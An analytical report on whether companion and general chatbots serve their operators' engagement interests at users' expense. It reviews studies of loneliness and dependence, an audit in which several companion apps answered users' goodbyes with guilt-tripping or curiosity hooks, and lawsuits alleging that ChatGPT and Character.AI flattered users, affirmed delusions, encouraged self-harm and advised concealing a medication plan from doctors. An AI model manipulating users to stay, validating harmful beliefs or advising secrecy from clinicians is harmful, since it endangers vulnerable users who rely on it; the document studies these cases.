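OpenAI's experiments from October 2025 could show that directly. If they compared the friendlier personalities with the default, the results would include both return rates and scores on the new test for emotional reliance. If a personality raised both return rates and emotional reliance, OpenAI would have had to choose between the memo's goal and the safety team's. The records would show whether anyone noticed the conflict and which goal the company chose.

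## Engagement and harm in companion chatbots

A company's interest in usage conflicts with its users' interests only if something that makes people use the product more also leaves them worse off. Companion apps are a good place to look for this conflict because they sell the relationship itself. Someone who asks ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet may need only one visit, but people return to a companion as they would to a friend. Long hours with a companion might mean that it is helping the user, or that it has displaced something better.

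### How companion apps earn money

Most of these apps let people chat for free and charge for extras, as De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. They make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and, on some apps, advertising. The paper reports 660 million users for XiaoIce, 4 million active users for Chai and 2.5 million for Replika, and says that around half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their chatbot.

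Public figures on engagement are patchy. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with professional ones such as ChatGPT. It also cites a figure of 20,000 queries a second for Character.AI, a fifth of Google Search's volume. The comparison with Google reflects intensity of use more than popularity, since one person can send a hundred messages in an evening of role-play.

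*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that many companion apps have sessions as long as those of gaming platforms but lose many of their users in the long run. The share of customers who leave in a given period is called *churn*. If a subscription costs P a month and a constant share c of subscribers cancels each month, the average subscriber pays P/c in total. At $10 a month and 20% churn, that is $50. Cutting churn to 15% raises it to about $67, a third more. An app with high churn therefore has a strong reason to try to keep users who are about to leave.

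### Fifteen minutes a day

Companion chatbots can make people less lonely, at least for a while. In one experiment, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues had people spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot or another person, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from about 34 to 27 in the chatbot group and from 38 to 31 in the group that talked to a person. YouTube made no clear difference, and the people who did nothing became lonelier. The groups were small (54 people used the chatbot), and the researchers excluded about half of all participants, mostly for failing a comprehension question, but the results held with those people included.

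In a second experiment, participants talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes every day for a week, and it again reduced their loneliness. People underestimated how much a chatbot would help. A further study suggested that it helped mainly by making them feel heard.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, describes the relief as temporary and notes that the human in the comparison was a stranger. Unlike a chatbot, a friend can introduce you to other people. The review also cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from taking their own lives. That is the users' own judgement, but it belongs in the same account as the deaths that families attribute to chatbots in court.

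In these experiments, sessions had a fixed length and the researchers who owned the chatbot earned nothing from it, so the results can't show what happens when an operator profits from longer sessions.

### A month with ChatGPT

OpenAI's research on attachment grew out of its new voice mode. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside testers with early access thanked the chatbot more often than usual and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. OpenAI then worked with the MIT Media Lab on a randomized trial, which Fang and colleagues describe. The trial required participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 of the 2,539 recruits finished.

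The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating with three kinds of conversation. People typed, spoke to a neutral voice, or spoke to an engaging voice that OpenAI had instructed to be more responsive and expressive. Each person also received a daily personal topic, such as what they were most grateful for, received a daily impersonal topic, or chose their own topics.

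Participants answered questionnaires on four outcomes:

- **Loneliness** is the feeling of being isolated, whether or not one is.
- **Socialization** is contact with family and friends.
- **Emotional dependence** covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a sense of needing it.
- **Problematic use** is compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life.

The engaging voice raised average use to 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for the text version. But when Fang and colleagues compared people who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, users of either voice were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than people who typed.

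That comparison may make the voices look better than they are, because it leaves out any harm from the extra minutes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engaging voice lowers a person's dependence score by 0.10 at any length of use, but also adds two minutes a day, and each extra minute raises the score by 0.06. The voice then raises dependence by 0.02 overall, even though a comparison at equal time shows a benefit. We need the overall effect to test for a conflict of interest, because the company wants the extra minutes.

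The trial does not clearly support the idea that a colder chatbot would be safer. Among people who used the chatbot longer each day, those with the neutral voice socialized less and had more problematic use than those who typed. The results for intimate conversation were also mixed. People given personal topics ended slightly lonelier than people who chose their own, but they were less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence.

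Overall, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks and socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, so either change could reflect the season or the holidays. Most participants showed little dependence, and the average score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

### Why heavy use and bad outcomes go together

Across all conditions, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day did worse on all four measures: they ended the month lonelier and more dependent, had more problematic use and socialized less. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and topic but let participants decide how long to use ChatGPT beyond a five-minute minimum, so the study can't show whether the extra use caused the harm. If it did, a company that raises use is hurting people.

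Fang and colleagues controlled for how lonely each participant was at the start, but they could not control for what happened to participants during the month. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 participants go through a break-up or lose a friend, and that half of them start using the chatbot heavily, compared with 5% of everyone else. Of the 95 heavy users, 50 (53%) would have had such a loss, compared with about 6% of the other 905 participants. Heavy users would then finish the month lonelier on average even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

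A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), shows this kind of self-selection. The researchers used automated classifiers to look for emotional signs, such as pet names or requests for support, in almost 400,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Most of these signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, the researchers found no clear evidence of such a difference. Outside the trial, people who wanted an emotional conversation had probably been choosing voice. They may also choose to spend more hours with the chatbot.

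Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode for up to three months, as part of an analysis of more than 3 million conversations that no human read. Most of these users almost never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Most users' behaviour barely changed over the period, but one small group became more emotional with the chatbot and another became less so.

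In a survey of 4,076 users, heavy voice users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, though few people in either group did. It appeared only on the website, and voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey probably missed some of the most attached users.

Phang and colleagues concede that they can't easily distinguish a model that pushes someone into emotional use from one that gives a person what they already wanted. These possibilities roughly match the operator–user view and the view that the conflict lies within the user. A trial that limited daily use for a randomly chosen group and left everyone else unrestricted would help, because the limit would not depend on anyone's mood. OpenAI could have run such a trial on the scale of its ordinary A/B tests, with users' consent.

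### A year with Character.AI

A month may be too short for a companion chatbot to change someone's social life. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used the app, how far they treated it as a companion and how much they confided in it.

Intensive use, treating the app as a companion, and confiding in it all tended to last. People who had used the app intensively at the start were also more likely, a year later, to treat it as a companion and confide in it. So a person may start using the app out of curiosity and end up in something like a relationship with it. But only intensive use predicted who would still be using the app, which is weak evidence against the idea that intimacy retains customers.

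People who used the app more at the second survey had lower wellbeing, even after Zhang and colleagues controlled for wellbeing a year earlier. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for part of the link. The link was small: someone whose use was one standard deviation above average had wellbeing about 0.08 standard deviations lower, roughly the difference between the 50th and 47th percentiles.

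Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, in which hours with the chatbot replace hours with people. Their data also fit the reverse, in which people who spend less time with others turn to the chatbot. They asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell which came first. Heavy use in the first survey had no direct link with wellbeing a year later, but continued heavy use did, and people whose lives had got worse in the meantime had more reason to continue.

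Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Those who returned had lower wellbeing at the start and had used the app less intensively. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but no adjustment can show what happened to the others. The study makes it more plausible that long-term use causes modest harm, but does not establish it.

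### When the user says goodbye

Studies of total use can't show whether the operator did anything to cause it, but a chatbot's reply to a goodbye can, because the user has just said they want to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23% included a farewell, and in the longest conversations the share could exceed half.

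The team then had GPT‑4o pose as a user on six popular apps, 200 times for each app. After four exchanges, GPT‑4o said it was leaving, and two researchers judged the app's reply. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it complained that the user was leaving too soon, tempted the user with a reason to stay, implied that the chatbot would suffer, or described holding the user back by force.

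| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried ads | Sold paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | yes | yes |
| Talkie | 57% | yes | yes |
| Replika | 31% | no | yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | no | yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | yes | yes |
| Flourish | 0% | no | no |

The average for the five apps that sold extras was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose as well as a profit motive), never did it in 200 attempts, so its true rate is unlikely to be above about 1.5%. This is the closest thing in the research to a comparison between operators with and without a strong interest in usage.

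But it is a comparison with a single app, which differs from the others in purpose as well as in income. Among the rest, the way an app earns money doesn't predict the rate well. Chai, which carried ads, had the lowest rate of the five, less than half that of Replika, which carried none. On Character.AI, some of the clinginess may come from the users who create the characters.

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed another 16 seconds. When it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 more messages and stayed another 98 seconds. The researchers describe the increase in messages as up to 14 times, although these averages imply nearly 16. Every manipulative reply they tested prolonged the conversation.

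The hint of something unsaid made people curious, and the pushier replies made some of them angry enough to argue, but enjoyment did not keep them chatting. Researchers read the conversations of 250 people who kept chatting and found that three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect doesn't depend on a long attachment.

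As Kleinberg and colleagues pointed out, a platform can't tell from session length when a user has stopped wanting more and is staying only on impulse. A goodbye roughly marks that moment, so an app that responds with a hook prolongs the part of the visit the user didn't want. A single hook took only about 80 seconds of people's time, though, and they reported enjoying the exchange no less than people who got a neutral farewell. The experiment shows that hooks keep people chatting after they've said they want to leave, but not that this lowers their wellbeing. Nobody has yet measured the effect of hundreds of such evenings.

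### Replika and OpenAI

In the 2020 dispute over Replika, these questions involved two companies, Replika as the operator and OpenAI as the developer. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexual exchanges were common. Use of the app boomed during the pandemic, which drew the attention of OpenAI's safety and policy staff.

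Some users' deep attachment became clear when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Steven Adler, who worked on the issue at OpenAI, recalls that distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies". In the argument among OpenAI's staff, Gretchen Krueger and others who worried about dependence could have cited those posts as evidence that people were relying on a system nobody had trained for therapy. Staff who thought adults should decide for themselves could have replied that these users said the app helped them.

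OpenAI and Replika both spoke for the user, but neither was neutral. OpenAI supplied the technology and had its reputation to consider, and Replika made money from users' attachment to its chatbot. The two companies eventually parted ways, and OpenAI's 2021 rule against "adult content" followed. The rule dealt with sex, which is easier to define than dependence, so it would not have applied to a nonsexual companion that a lonely person couldn't stop using.

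Replika later removed erotic role-play, and De Freitas and colleagues note that users reacted with something like grief. An operator that has encouraged attachment can therefore hurt users by removing a feature as well as by keeping it, as OpenAI found with GPT‑4o.

### Which practices point to an engagement motive

The researchers who ran the week-long loneliness experiment had nothing to gain from usage, yet they instructed their chatbot to be caring and friendly, gave it a memory of earlier conversations, and had it check in with anyone who had been silent for two minutes. A company's use of these features is therefore weak evidence that it puts usage first. An expressive voice is also weak evidence, because in the OpenAI–MIT trial it raised use without clearly making people worse off.

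Needy and threatening replies may lose a company customers, even though they look like a sign of greed. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people read a single exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. A neutral farewell scored 46 out of 100, a reply that begged the user not to leave scored 70, and one in which the chatbot grabbed the user by the arm scored 74. A company carefully protecting its subscriptions would avoid such replies. They may have come from romantic fiction in the model's training data, or from a company training the model on session length without checking how customers felt afterwards.

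The hint of something unsaid is harder to explain innocently. It prolonged conversations the most, and it scored 43 for intention to leave, no worse than the neutral farewell. It didn't make people enjoy the conversation more, so training on users' approval wouldn't obviously produce it, but training or testing on conversation length would reward it directly. Imitation of human small talk could still produce it. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether it came from training or from instructions, and whether the companies knew.

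Decisions that people make outside the model are less likely to be accidental than behaviour it learns in training. Replika put erotic messages behind a payment and advertised that its app "genuinely cares about you", and neither choice could have come from a faulty reward signal. Charging for something that people want isn't a betrayal in itself, since the app has costs to cover, but it becomes a conflict of interest if the company knows that some customers are too attached to refuse. The advertisement raises a simpler problem, because it invites reliance by claiming a concern that the software can't have.

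Developers could fix how their chatbots respond to goodbyes with little effort, by instructing the model to accept a farewell or by screening the reply that follows one. The companies have had a public list of the tactics, with a rate for each app, since August 2025. If an app still uses them, its operator is tolerating a known fault that increases use, as the operator–user conflict view predicts. Anyone could check by repeating the audit with a few accounts and a list of farewells.

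## What the lawsuits over deaths and other harms allege

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Her lawyers describe it as the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company. Families have since filed many more, mostly against OpenAI, and nine states have sued OpenAI too.

A complaint gives one side's account. Lawyers pick severe cases and describe them in terms that existing law recognizes, so the suits can't show how common a harm is. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents Garcia and several of the families suing OpenAI, began in 2021 in response to social media's effects on teenagers. When its lawyers allege that a company built a chatbot to keep people hooked, they are reusing a theory from their cases against social media companies. The repetition of this claim across so many complaints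 is therefore weak evidence that it is true.

### The Garcia order

Garcia's original complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024) accused Character.AI, its two founders and Google of defective design, negligence, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and other wrongs. She alleged that Sewell became attached to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, some of which exchanged sexual messages with him. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without one of them. He left his basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for faster replies and exclusive content. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. In their last exchange, in February 2024, the character urged him to come home to her, and he died soon afterwards.

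In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, but the court let almost all of the claims proceed. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

Character.AI's main defence was that its chatbots' replies are speech, which the First Amendment protects. Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but found that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model count as speech. The company compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protects because games communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music. Conway asked how a chatbot resembled a game in that respect. She also cited Justice Amy Coney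 Barrett, who had wondered whether a company that leaves decisions to a language model has itself chosen to express anything. Conway left open whether the replies were speech, saying she was not prepared to hold that they were "at this stage", and the company could have raised the point again later.

The defendants also argued that the app was a service, not a product, which would have defeated the product-liability claims. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, so a publisher isn't strictly liable for what a reader does after reading a book. Conway therefore let Garcia bring product claims over defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters programmed with human mannerisms, but not over the ideas or expressions in the app.

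Sycophancy falls close to the line between expression and design. A single reply praising a dangerous plan looks like expression, but a trained tendency to agree with whatever the user proposes looks more like a design choice, because engineers can measure and reduce it without objecting to any one sentence. Conway treated programmed stuttering and "Uhm" as part of the design even though they reach the user as words, which suggests that a habit of agreeing could count too.

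The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction "completely nonsensical". He argues that an app's design is part of its developer's expression, and that nobody can describe the app's defects without describing what it communicates. He also thinks strings of words are speech by definition, and that the only open question is whose speech they are. The free-speech group FIRE, on its case page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, criticizes Conway's analysis as cursory and notes that the defendants had no automatic right to an immediate appeal.

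Conway also rejected the argument that Character.AI owed Sewell no duty of care. She held that the company had a duty because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control, even though it did not have custody of him, as a hospital has of a patient. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because that claim normally requires physical contact.

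The claim that came closest to describing a conflict between operator and user was unjust enrichment, under which a defendant must give back a benefit that it would be unfair to keep. Garcia alleged that Character.AI took Sewell's subscription fees and personal data, then used the data to hold his attention and collect more. Conway let this claim proceed because she couldn't yet say that access to the app was adequate compensation for the data. Goldman replies that almost every business uses customers' data to bring them back, and that courts don't normally ask whether a bargain was good.

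Conway let Garcia pursue Google too, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component of a defective product. The founders developed the underlying technology while working at Google, which later sold their company computing services. Goldman warns that, on this reasoning, any developer that supplies a model for someone else's chatbot could be strictly liable for harm the chatbot causes. In the case of the toy rabbit, a family could then sue the developer as well as the seller.

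The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided what caused Sewell's death and no higher court reviewed the order. Other judges may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### Raine and OpenAI's defence

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they accused the company of making design choices that put engagement ahead of safety, and said ChatGPT had built a relationship with Adam while drawing him away from people who could have supported him. Courthouse News quotes their claim that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated whatever he expressed, including his most harmful thoughts. That phrase does not explain why OpenAI designed it that way, so it is consistent with both a failure to serve the user and a conflict between operator and user. The Raines'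 amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, also lists unidentified employees and investors as defendants.

OpenAI responded to the Adam Raine lawsuit in November 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* quotes the company's list of possible causes, which includes "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". TechSpot reports that OpenAI also cited its terms, which forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm and tell them not to treat ChatGPT as their only source of truth.

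OpenAI also disputed that ChatGPT caused the death. It said Adam had a history of mental illness and had ignored suggestions to seek help (Asianet Newsable, 2025). By its count, ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI (2025) said the complaint had used selected parts of his chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December the family chose to keep only some of them sealed.

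The hundred referrals support both sides' arguments. They show that ChatGPT didn't simply encourage Adam and that he repeatedly saw advice to get help, but also that the system detected the danger more than a hundred times and the conversations continued anyway. When the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that some of its safeguards might not work in longer conversations.

The misuse defence depends largely on whether the company could have foreseen such use. After OpenAI published its October 2025 estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning, it could hardly call such conversations unforeseeable. Adam died in April, six months before the estimate, so his parents need other evidence of what the company could have known by then.

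Misuse need not defeat a claim entirely, because a California jury can divide responsibility between the parties. If it valued the family's loss at $5 million and assigned OpenAI 60% of the responsibility, the family would receive $3 million. The family would receive nothing if the jury decided that ChatGPT played no substantial part in the death.

### The cases in San Francisco

In San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI so that one judge could handle their shared questions before trial. The plaintiffs who made the request had listed eight cases, and four more joined before the hearing. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines, who had filed first, opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents a murdered woman's estate. Murphy paused all twelve suits until a coordinating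 judge could take over, but still required the parties to discuss outstanding disputes over documents. Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* reports that the Judicial Council, which oversees the state's courts, has since ordered the coordination as Proceeding No. 5431.

According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the original eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, two of them minors. In the other three, the users themselves are suing.

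All eight lawsuits allege that OpenAI fostered dependency through a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, constant availability and "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement". Some of these design features are better evidence than others of a conflict between operator and user. People want a chatbot that remembers them and works at night, but it is harder to see how pressing them to continue a conversation serves them.

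The court has yet to decide some basic questions. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI maintains, a service, and whether the First Amendment protects its replies. Another is whether OpenAI can rely on Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. That law fits social media better than chatbots, because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model.

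In October 2026 the legal organization Tech Justice Law filed four more suits with other lawyers and expected them to join the proceeding. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), published late in the year, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

### Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker from Greenwich, Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. That December, First County Bank sued OpenAI in state court on behalf of Adams's estate. About three weeks later, a representative of Soelberg's estate sued in federal court.

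Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Massachusetts*, a press release from the Soelberg estate's lawyers, alleges that Soelberg spent hundreds of hours with GPT‑4o, which first confirmed his suspicions and then began suggesting delusions of its own, which its memory allowed it to build on. When he asked it for a clinical evaluation, it allegedly told him that his "Delusion Risk Score" was "Near zero". If this is true, ChatGPT failed him by his own standard, because he had asked whether his mind was sound and it didn't need to guess what he would want on reflection.

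OpenAI argued that the federal case should not continue alongside the state one. Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). He reasoned that whether GPT‑4o caused Soelberg's suicide by encouraging delusions and self-harm is a different question from whether it caused Adams's death by encouraging harm to others.

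The same difference affects classification. Soelberg's death could be a failure to serve the user, or an operator–user conflict if OpenAI kept the validating model because people returned to it. Neither label covers his mother's death, because she wasn't the user. Her estate is suing over what ChatGPT told her son.

Better service to the user might have saved Adams, because her son would probably not have wanted to kill her if he had been thinking clearly. But that protection would be accidental, since a chatbot that served its user faithfully would also give better help to someone planning an attack with a clear head. Adams's case calls for a limit on what a chatbot may do for its user, even when he would still want its help on reflection.

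Product liability law can already handle her case. Manufacturers are often liable for injuries to bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with defective brakes. Judge Conway noted that Florida extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders decades ago, and California has a similar rule.

A woman suing as Jane Doe also took no part in the conversations at issue. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that ChatGPT worsened a stalker's delusions and helped him plan violence. She says she reported him to OpenAI, which called her notice "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. Her first claim in *Doe v. OpenAI* (2026) is negligent entrustment, which normally applies to someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk. On that theory, OpenAI's fault was giving a dangerous user access. The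 Tumbler Ridge families make a related complaint, that OpenAI should have alerted the police before a school shooting.

### Habib, Wan and harm without an engagement theory

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that for nearly three years he had used ChatGPT only occasionally, for topics such as homework, cameras and hiking routes. In January he asked it whether Stoicism was a cult, because he wanted to avoid anything harmful. His parents allege that over the next three months it steered him towards nihilism and reinforced dangerous ideas about life and death, although it knew his age. They say that 23 days before he died he asked it directly about ending his life, and that OpenAI never alerted them.

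Mathias's case fits the idea of a habit-forming product less well than Sewell Setzer's does. He had no history of heavy use, and a chatbot that follows a teenager's interest wherever it leads could do this under any operator. But his family says police found that prolonged exposure to personalized discussions contributed to his death, so longer use in his final months may have played a part. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced the suit together with two others, in which Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege harm to their mental health.

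IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that Bowen Wan's parents allege GPT‑4o drew up a 25-day schedule for stopping her epilepsy medicine, which no doctor had approved. They also say it advised her not to mention the plan at a medical appointment and praised her for refusing a blood test that might have revealed it. These allegations don't depend on any claim about engagement. Her neurologist told the *New York Times* that he would not have considered taking her off the drug. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that her parents accuse ChatGPT of in effect practising medicine without a licence.

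None of this depends on how often Wan came back, so a chatbot run without a profit motive could have given the same advice. Her conflicting aims explain why she might have asked for the plan, but they don't excuse advice to hide it. A doctor who knew about the plan could have explained the danger and discussed other treatments that might have served both aims.

Her parents rely heavily on the Model Spec. It bars ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted text, a rule users can't override, but gives its guidance on regulated medical advice lower authority. The complaint says OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". The Raines made a similar comparison, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They alleged that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations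 about self-harm.

If the comparison reveals a conflict of interest, it is about legal risk rather than usage, because large copyright owners are more likely to sue than users who got bad advice. But there is also an innocent explanation. Copied passages are easier to recognize than dangerous medical advice, and OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. A ban on discussing prescriptions would leave many of them worse informed.

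OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said Wan had used a model it has since discontinued. It withdrew GPT‑4o from ChatGPT the day after she reportedly died. The withdrawal protects later users but doesn't affect whether the model was defective when Wan used it.

### What the states allege

Bernard and Hendrix report that Florida's June 2026 suit raises concerns similar to those in the eight filed on 14 October by Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but each state sued in its own courts. Judges in nine states could therefore rule differently on much the same questions.

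The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They cite its age ratings of 12+ and 13+, its largely abandoned non-profit status and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Private plaintiffs usually have to connect a false statement to their own loss. In Florida, for example, Garcia had to plead a deceptive act, causation and actual damages. An attorney general can often seek penalties for the statement itself, so a state can bring a strong case without proving what caused any one death.

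The harms the states list have different kinds of causes. Their argument that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to build dependency describes a conflict between operator and user. Poor tax advice is more likely to be an error, since nobody gains from it. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, a conflict of interest that doesn't depend on flattery. Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which mainly concerns third parties. A proposed class action filed the day before on behalf of a mother and her two children also concerns children's data.

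### What each allegation implies

| Allegation | Where it appears | View it implies | Evidence that could change the classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design to maximize use | Garcia, Raine, the San Francisco petition, the eight states | Operator–user conflict | Records showing that staff believed longer use helped people |
| Validation of a harmful wish | Raine, Soelberg, Wan | Single-principal failure, or conflict within the user if they also wanted the opposite | Proof that the company kept the validation because it raised usage |
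| Failed crisis safeguards | Raine, Habib | Single-principal failure | Proof that the company held back a working safeguard to protect usage or save money |
| Silence towards parents | Habib | None of the three alone, since it depends on whether the chatbot also serves the parents | Proof that the company feared losing young users if it told their parents |
| False safety claims | The eight states | Operator–user conflict, because the claims win customers | Records showing that the company had good reason to believe them |

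Outsiders can most easily check the allegation that safeguards failed, because transcripts show what the user wrote and how the chatbot responded. The allegation that companies designed chatbots to maximize use is the hardest to check without internal documents, because the same feature may please people, help them and keep them online. Company records would therefore help the plaintiffs' lawyers most with this allegation, which is the one they make most often.

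### Why a court need not choose between the views

Kristie Carrier, a Canadian, sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the suicide of her daughter Alice. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes the case as one of a growing number alleging that ChatGPT encouraged or aided self-harm. *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) lists seven claims, which closely match those in the Raines' suit: defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence; unfair competition; wrongful death; and a claim that passed from Alice to her estate. Carrier could win on these without proving why OpenAI built ChatGPT as it did.

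In California a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Suppose a firmer rule about prescription drugs would prevent four deaths a year but leave a million people waiting for a doctor to answer a simple question. A jury would weigh those figures the same way whether OpenAI left out the rule to keep users happy or because nobody thought of it.

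The jury would also ask whether a safer design was feasible. Goldman considers a bias towards telling people what they want to hear "currently inherent" in these models, which could help a defendant. But OpenAI found GPT‑5 far less sycophantic than its predecessor. It reported this four months after Adam Raine's death and six months before Wan's, so this evidence that a safer design was feasible helps her parents more than his.

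A plaintiff claiming failure to warn must show that the company knew or should have known of a risk, gave no adequate warning, and could have prevented the harm by giving one. Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the danger, and Conway accepted this as enough for the claim to proceed. Warning the user may help less, since telling people that flattery came from an AI didn't weaken its effect in experiments by Cheng and her colleagues. A company could therefore meet its legal duty with a notice while the flattery remained as harmful as before.

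A deception claim depends on whether what a company said was true. OpenAI has promised not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and a state that obtained records contradicting that promise could sue without having to prove that longer use hurt anyone. This gives companies an awkward incentive not to publish commitments about engagement.

OpenAI's defences also don't depend on the company's motive. If a user's illness or misuse was the sole cause of a death, OpenAI wouldn't be liable even if it had trained ChatGPT to maximize usage.

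Some claims do depend on the company's reasons. Four of the original eight San Francisco cases rely on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. A chatbot can't commit a crime, so the plaintiffs have to show that people at OpenAI acted deliberately, which is hard if the company misread its users' ratings. Punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the plaintiff, also require more than error. A California jury can award them for malice, which includes conscious disregard for people's safety. To get punitive damages for sycophancy, a family would need evidence that managers knew the flattery was harming vulnerable users and kept it anyway.

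## Whom a chatbot serves when the user is a child

Mathias Habib's parents complain that OpenAI never alerted them to the danger their son was in. They assume the company owed something to them as well as to him. When the user is a child, at least three parties have a claim on what the chatbot does: the child, the parents responsible for the child, and the company.

Suppose a 15-year-old girl called Lena tells a chatbot that she has been hurting herself, and asks it to keep this secret. Her mother would want to know at once. The company would like Lena to keep her account, which she may delete if the chatbot tells anyone. If the chatbot stays silent, Lena gets what she asked for and the company keeps its user, but she may be no safer.

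### How many minors use chatbots

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, and their parents, in autumn 2025. According to Courthouse News, 64% of the teenagers used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily. Most wanted information, help with schoolwork or fun. Only 16% used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support.

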